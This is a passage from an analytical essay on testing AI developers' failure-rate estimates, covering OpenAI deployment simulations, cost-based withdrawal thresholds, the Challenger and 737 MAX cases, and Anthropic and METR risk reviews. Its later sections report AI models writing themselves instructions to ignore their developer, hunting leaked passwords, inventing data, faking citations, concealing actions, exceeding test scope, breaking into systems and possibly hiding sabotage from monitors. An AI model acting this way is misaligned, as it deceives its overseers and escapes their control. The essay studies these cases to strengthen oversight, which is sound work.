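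Nor did the problem extend to everything involving tools. The forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, even though the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. (Errors from the environment and from changed conversations can cancel, so this may have been partly luck.)

If one forecast turns out to be badly wrong before the other results are in, the developer should therefore find out what it depended on. If the simulated browser was faulty, the other forecasts that rely on browsing need much wider priors, but a forecast about harassment needs only a slightly wider one because it depends mostly on what the user and the model write.

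The main lesson of the miss for the next release is that some forecasts may be badly wrong. One of the 20 forecasts so far was. Assuming a uniform prior for the share of bad forecasts, an unchanged method and independent misses, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the next 20 will be equally bad. The developer can't tell in advance which one it will be, so every forecast needs some allowance for a large error, even though most will be fairly accurate.

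An outside auditor who relies on public data needs a wider prior. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts, but they have been hard to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) predicted that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the harassment policy, and warned that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. In July, OpenAI reported that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use because the simulation had since changed too much.

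The July report also shows that such changes can have a large effect. It predicts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier forecast for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulates both models in the same way, the report finds no significant difference in harassment between them, so most of the drop must come from changes in the measurement or the traffic. A developer who wants to learn from forecast errors has to keep the old method long enough to score the forecasts made with it.

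OpenAI tested the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 respond again in conversations with its own users. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be sampling error, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not. These figures can't replace a real forecast, because they leave out any change in how people use the new model.

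The company now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one to reduce the effect of an unrealistic environment. This works if the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally. The GPT-5.6 Sol simulation contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the GPT-5.4 simulation contained about three cases where a realistic one would have contained about 70.

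OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 when used as a coding agent inside the company. It then monitored real internal use and found increases of similar size to those predicted. This is a success for the method, though the report gives no figures for the real increases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) predicts fewer serious cases from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, a drop of 53%. Given sampling error alone, the drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. The drop was slightly larger, at 57%, among tasks where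 neither model showed such awareness. This is some evidence that test awareness doesn't explain the drop, but only if the models put their suspicions into words.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

### Failures too rare to simulate

All these errors are in forecasts of fairly common failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 50 in 10 million. The failure in our running example is 50 times rarer than that. If a simulation of 200,000 conversations found no cases of it, the forecast would be 25 per 10 million whatever the true rate, because the researchers add half a case to every count.

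For events as rare as 1 in 10 million, Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations likely to provoke the failure, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They acknowledge this won't work if the failure comes from a new ability that old conversations never required, and they recommend other kinds of testing for such risks.

A developer's estimate for a failure this rare is therefore an extrapolation, and its errors are probably larger than those in this study. The extremism forecast that was at least 30 times too low shows the danger, because it relied on tests that none of the three earlier models had failed. For a one-in-10-million failure, a typical error of 1.7 and a tail with c = 1.8 are best treated as the optimistic end of the range.

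## How much evidence to require when failures are severe

The thresholds so far are meant for judging whether the estimate is accurate, so they would be the same for a chatbot that recommends the wrong film and one that explains how to make a weapon. But a developer also has to decide whether to keep relying on the estimate, and a mistake about weapons does far more harm than a mistake about films.

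### A threshold based on costs

The developer first chooses a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which it would still be safe to rely on the estimate. It can then make two mistakes. It can withdraw the estimate although the true rate is tolerable, at a cost W, or keep the estimate although the true rate is too high, at a cost H. If p is the probability that the rate is too high, withdrawing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and keeping has an expected cost of p × H. Withdrawing is therefore cheaper when

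p > W/(W + H)

Suppose the tolerable rate in the running example is 2.4 failures per 10 million conversations, near the top of the range the developer considered plausible. The table gives p at a detection rate of 10%, first for the gamma(2, 2) prior and then for the mixture that puts 10% of its weight on gamma(1, 0.1).

| Detected failures | Probability of a rate above 2.4, gamma(2, 2) | Probability of a rate above 2.4, mixture |
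|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 | 16% | 21% |
| 4 | 28% | 40% |
| 5 | 42% | 61% |
| 6 | 57% | 80% |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the developer withdraws the estimate after six detections under the gamma(2, 2) prior or five under the mixture prior. If keeping a wrong estimate is 19 times as bad as withdrawing a correct one, the threshold is 5%, and two detections are enough under either prior.

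Under the same rule, the developer should withdraw when the Bayes factor reaches W/H divided by the prior odds that the rate is too high. Those odds are about 1 to 20 under gamma(2, 2). If W and H are equal, the count must therefore be about 20 times as probable under a rate that is too high as under a tolerable one. If H is 19 times W, it only has to be about 1.05 times as probable.

For very severe failures, the developer needs evidence to keep the estimate. If keeping a wrong estimate is 999 times as bad as a needless withdrawal, the threshold is 0.1%, but under gamma(2, 2) the probability of a rate above 2.4 is 4.8% before launch. The model would have to handle about 185 million conversations with no detections before that probability fell below 0.1%. Users would bear the risk in the meantime, so the developer should look for evidence outside deployment.

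The rule treats a rate of 3 and a rate of 30 as equally bad. If harm grows with the number of failures, the developer can instead average the amount by which the rate exceeds 2.4, counting tolerable rates as zero. After six detections, this average is 0.5 under gamma(2, 2) and 2.5 under the mixture. The prior's upper tail therefore matters much more when harm is proportional to the rate.

### Should costs affect the verdict at all?

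There is a good argument for deciding whether to withdraw an estimate without weighing how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a developer considers keeping an estimate when the failure rate is intolerable 19 times as bad as withdrawing it when the rate is tolerable. After two detections, the developer withdraws the estimate even though there is still a 93% probability that the rate is tolerable. Anyone who took the withdrawal as proof of a bad forecast would usually be wrong. People also weigh these errors differently, and a hospital and a games company may reasonably want different thresholds for the same model.

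Using a fixed cut-off still means choosing how to weigh the two errors. The 5% test rejects the estimate at four detections but not at three. Under the cost rule, that is the right policy only if keeping a wrong estimate is between 2.6 and 5.4 times as bad as a needless withdrawal. A developer who uses the test has in effect chosen a ratio in that range, probably without noticing.

The developer can satisfy both sides by publishing p separately from the decision. The hospital and the games company can then apply their own losses to the same probability.

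However, accounting for the severity of failures doesn't make up for a poorly known detection rate. If the monitors catch 60% of failures, six detections leave only a 0.1% probability of a rate above 2.4 under gamma(2, 2), and the developer should keep the estimate even if the losses are weighted 19 to 1.

### Withdrawing an estimate and halting a product

A developer who withdraws an estimate stops using it to justify decisions, tells the people who relied on it, and investigates. The model can stay in use. Halting the model deprives every user of it and does much more harm than withdrawing the estimate, so it requires a higher probability that the estimate is wrong.

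The same rule covers both decisions, with different losses for each. Suppose the ratio of losses is 19 to 1 for withdrawing the estimate and 1 to 1 for halting the model. Under gamma(2, 2), the developer withdraws the estimate at two detections and halts the model at six. At two to five detections, it might restrict the feature involved or have people read more conversations, which would also improve the detection rate.

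Treating the two decisions as one is dangerous. If admitting that an estimate is wrong automatically means a shutdown, a company has a strong reason not to admit it.

### The Space Shuttle

Every loss of a spacecraft is detected, so disagreement about the risk comes from the prior. NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's Appendix F to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

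| Chance of loss per flight | Probability of 24 flights without a loss | Probability of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 22% |

Under the managers' estimate, the probability of a loss by the 25th flight was about one in 4,000. The record of 24 successes and then a loss was nearly 800 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. Someone who had given the engineers a 1% chance of being right should have raised it to 89% after the loss.

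Plain updating from a confident prior would not have reached that result. If we treat the managers' estimate as a gamma(1, 100,000) prior, one loss in 25 flights raises the expected risk only to about 1 in 50,000.

The 24 successful flights were very weak evidence for the managers' figure. Someone who started with equal confidence in both figures would still have given the engineers' figure a 44% probability just before the Challenger launch. By the cost rule, NASA should already have withdrawn the managers' estimate if keeping a wrong estimate was at least 1.3 times as bad as dropping a correct one.

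Feynman looked for evidence beyond the count of shuttle losses. He cited a failure rate of 1 in 25 from nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. He also argued that if the risk were as high as the engineers thought, shuttle flights should show near-failures, and they did. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. Officials noted that the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

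He also found that NASA's definition of failure had changed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a completely broken one. By that definition, no Shuttle engine had failed. A developer could similarly lower its failure count by deciding after launch that a dangerous answer was harmless because nobody acted on it.

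### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA issued a directive, which FlightGlobal dates to November 7, ordering airlines to remind pilots how to respond. It then estimated the remaining risk.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of that estimate. In its December 3 analysis, the FAA concluded that without a software fix the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, even with the directive in force. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.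 According to Roll Call (2019), a second risk assessment then led the FAA to ground the fleet.

The forecast of 15 crashes assumed 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, but the FAA was deciding about a few months, and the fleet had only 387 aircraft by March. If the risk is spread evenly, the forecast implies roughly one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. On these figures, the chance of another crash was about 1% by the date of the second accident and 2% or 3% by July. By the cost rule, waiting was justified if a needless grounding would have been at least about a fortieth as bad as a crash.

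The figures themselves were doubtful. The fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft in the 17 months before the first crash. If it grew steadily, the crash rate was one in about 170 aircraft-years, more than 50 times the rate the FAA forecast. For the forecast to be right, either the first crash was very bad luck or the directive had to make the aircraft dozens of times safer.

The FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS malfunctioned. The committee's staff thought this was far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. FAA guidance allows four seconds. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test pilot's response. If ten pilots in 100 would have responded wrongly, the risk was ten times as high and the chance of a crash before July was over 20%.

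The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash, but he later wrote that it had known about the faulty sensor and the response of MCAS. He also told the committee that no number of accidents is acceptable, which cannot serve as a threshold because no aircraft has a crash risk of zero. Roll Call also reports that the agency said it had used the analysis to validate its directive to pilots. The analysis forecast 15 crashes with the directive in force, so it is odd support for relying on the directive, except as a temporary measure.

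The FAA had stopped relying on the original design, because it required a change to MCAS, but had not grounded the plane. That approach can be reasonable, but it failed here because the case for waiting depended on an untested assumption about pilots, and the FAA had no margin for that assumption being wrong. The Columbian reports that a National Academies of Sciences expert panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method, although the agency declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel.

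### When a developer calls a risk low

NASA's managers gave a number, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses verbal grades for its main claims about misalignment (AI models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Anthropic considers the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and unknown severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely". Until someone says which rates "low" covers, no count of failures can contradict it, just as none can contradict a very vague prior.

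In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

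The doubt about the methods is the most damaging of these points, because an assessment that would come out "low" either way provides almost no evidence. Suppose an assessment reaches that verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who began with a 20% probability of high risk should come away with 17%. (These percentages are invented, and METR gave none.)

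METR had faced a related problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) doubted the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, which had missed some milder misbehaviour. It was more confident in the result because the model had been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. But the count of major incidents would also be zero if the model had successfully hidden its sabotage.

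Monitoring can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The effective exposure during those months was zero for any failure that only that classifier would have caught.

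### What published incidents can show

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models, starting with six. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that one unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and that OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. It also reports that another model searched public code for leaked passwords and then invented the earnings data it had failed to find.

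These cases prove that the behaviours occur, so they would refute any estimate of exactly zero. They give a minimum count of failures but not a rate, because OpenAI has not said how many summaries the model wrote. An instruction in one summary may carry over into the next, so the 27 failures may not be independent.

For other cases, even the count is missing. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one kind of concealment happened "many" times and that OpenAI did not specify how often a model had faked a citation. OpenAI warns developers in its guide to *Misalignment monitoring* that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

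Disclosure also adds another stage to the counting model. If a developer publishes a share s of the failures it detects, the expected number of published cases is

λ × N × d × s

OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary, and s, the share of cases it discloses, was clearly below one before the scheme began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged not having disclosed the episode. A rise in published cases after September may therefore reflect a larger s, even if the models misbehave no more often than before. OpenAI now promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days, which limits the delay but doesn't set the value of s.

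Some of the failure counts Anthropic has published include the number of runs observed. For example, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a security test in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%). This rate would be a poor forecast for ordinary use because the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access.

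Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, then a fourth in a set the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four and no others as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time, and incidents that are hard to spot are less likely to be among the known ones. All four also came from tests built by one partner with the same faulty setup, so they are closer to one failure repeated four times than to four independent events, and dividing four by 481 million would give a meaningless rate.

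### Who should set the prior and the threshold?

The developer knows its earlier models, traffic and monitors best, so it is the natural source of the prior. It can also argue that it needs room to change its rules as the technology changes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this argument to defend a new safety policy. According to a critic, that policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

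The cost rule gives a reason not to let the developer choose the threshold. A company bears most of the loss from a needless withdrawal, but other people bear much of the harm from a failure. Suppose keeping a wrong estimate does society 19 times as much harm as a needless withdrawal, and the company bears the full loss from a withdrawal but only one nineteenth of the harm from keeping the estimate. The company's own threshold is then 50% when it should be 5%, even if everyone there is honest and calculates correctly. Feynman suspected a less honest motive at NASA, where he thought managers may have given their figure partly to secure government funding.

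Outside evaluators could correct for this. Amodei has proposed that AI companies give such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have, and Anthropic has committed to do so. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that the evaluator METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority.

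METR's reviews give some support to both sides. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with wide access can evidently disagree in public. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up competitors. Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion on trust.

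A government regulator has more authority, but even an independent regulator needs to check the inputs. The FAA had authority over Boeing and still accepted a weak assumption about pilots. It seems best to have the developer propose the prior, an outside auditor measure the detection rate, and a body that answers to the people at risk set the tolerable rate and the cost ratio. The developer would still have a say on the costs of withdrawal, which it knows best.

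### What to publish before launch

Whoever sets the numbers, outsiders can test an estimate only if the developer fixes certain things before the count begins. OpenAI's registered forecasts show that a company can do some of this. A complete statement would include:

- the definition of a failure, including how to treat near-failures and who decides doubtful cases
- the prior as a full distribution, or at least its mean and several upper percentiles
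- the unit of exposure, the expected amount of use and the date of the count
- the detection rate, with its margin of error and the test that produced it
- the procedure for confirming detections, and a commitment to publish the total even when the details must stay secret
- the tolerable rate, the cost ratios, and the counts at which the developer will withdraw the estimate or halt the model
- the prior or method that will replace a withdrawn estimate.

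*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) covers some of the same ground from the perspective of the institution that receives the reports. Its framework's seven dimensions include whether reporting is enforced and whether a system collects reports only of actual harm or also of events that could have caused it. The Shuttle's eroded seals are a strong argument for collecting both.

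Some of this information is sensitive. Exact traffic figures could help competitors, and details of the monitors could help people evade them. A developer can deposit those parts with an auditor before launch and publish the rest, as long as the auditor is allowed to confirm later that nothing changed.

In the running example, the developer could state that it expects 1 confirmed failure per 10 million conversations, with a gamma(2, 2) prior, and that the tolerable rate is 2.4. It would count detections over the first 100 million conversations, withdraw the estimate at two, and halt the model at six. Its audit with 100 planted failures gave a detection rate of 10%, with a range from 5.5% to 17.4%. The developer should add that, across this range, the threshold for withdrawing the estimate could be anywhere from one to three detections, and the threshold for halting the model from five to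 eight. A larger audit before launch would narrow both ranges.
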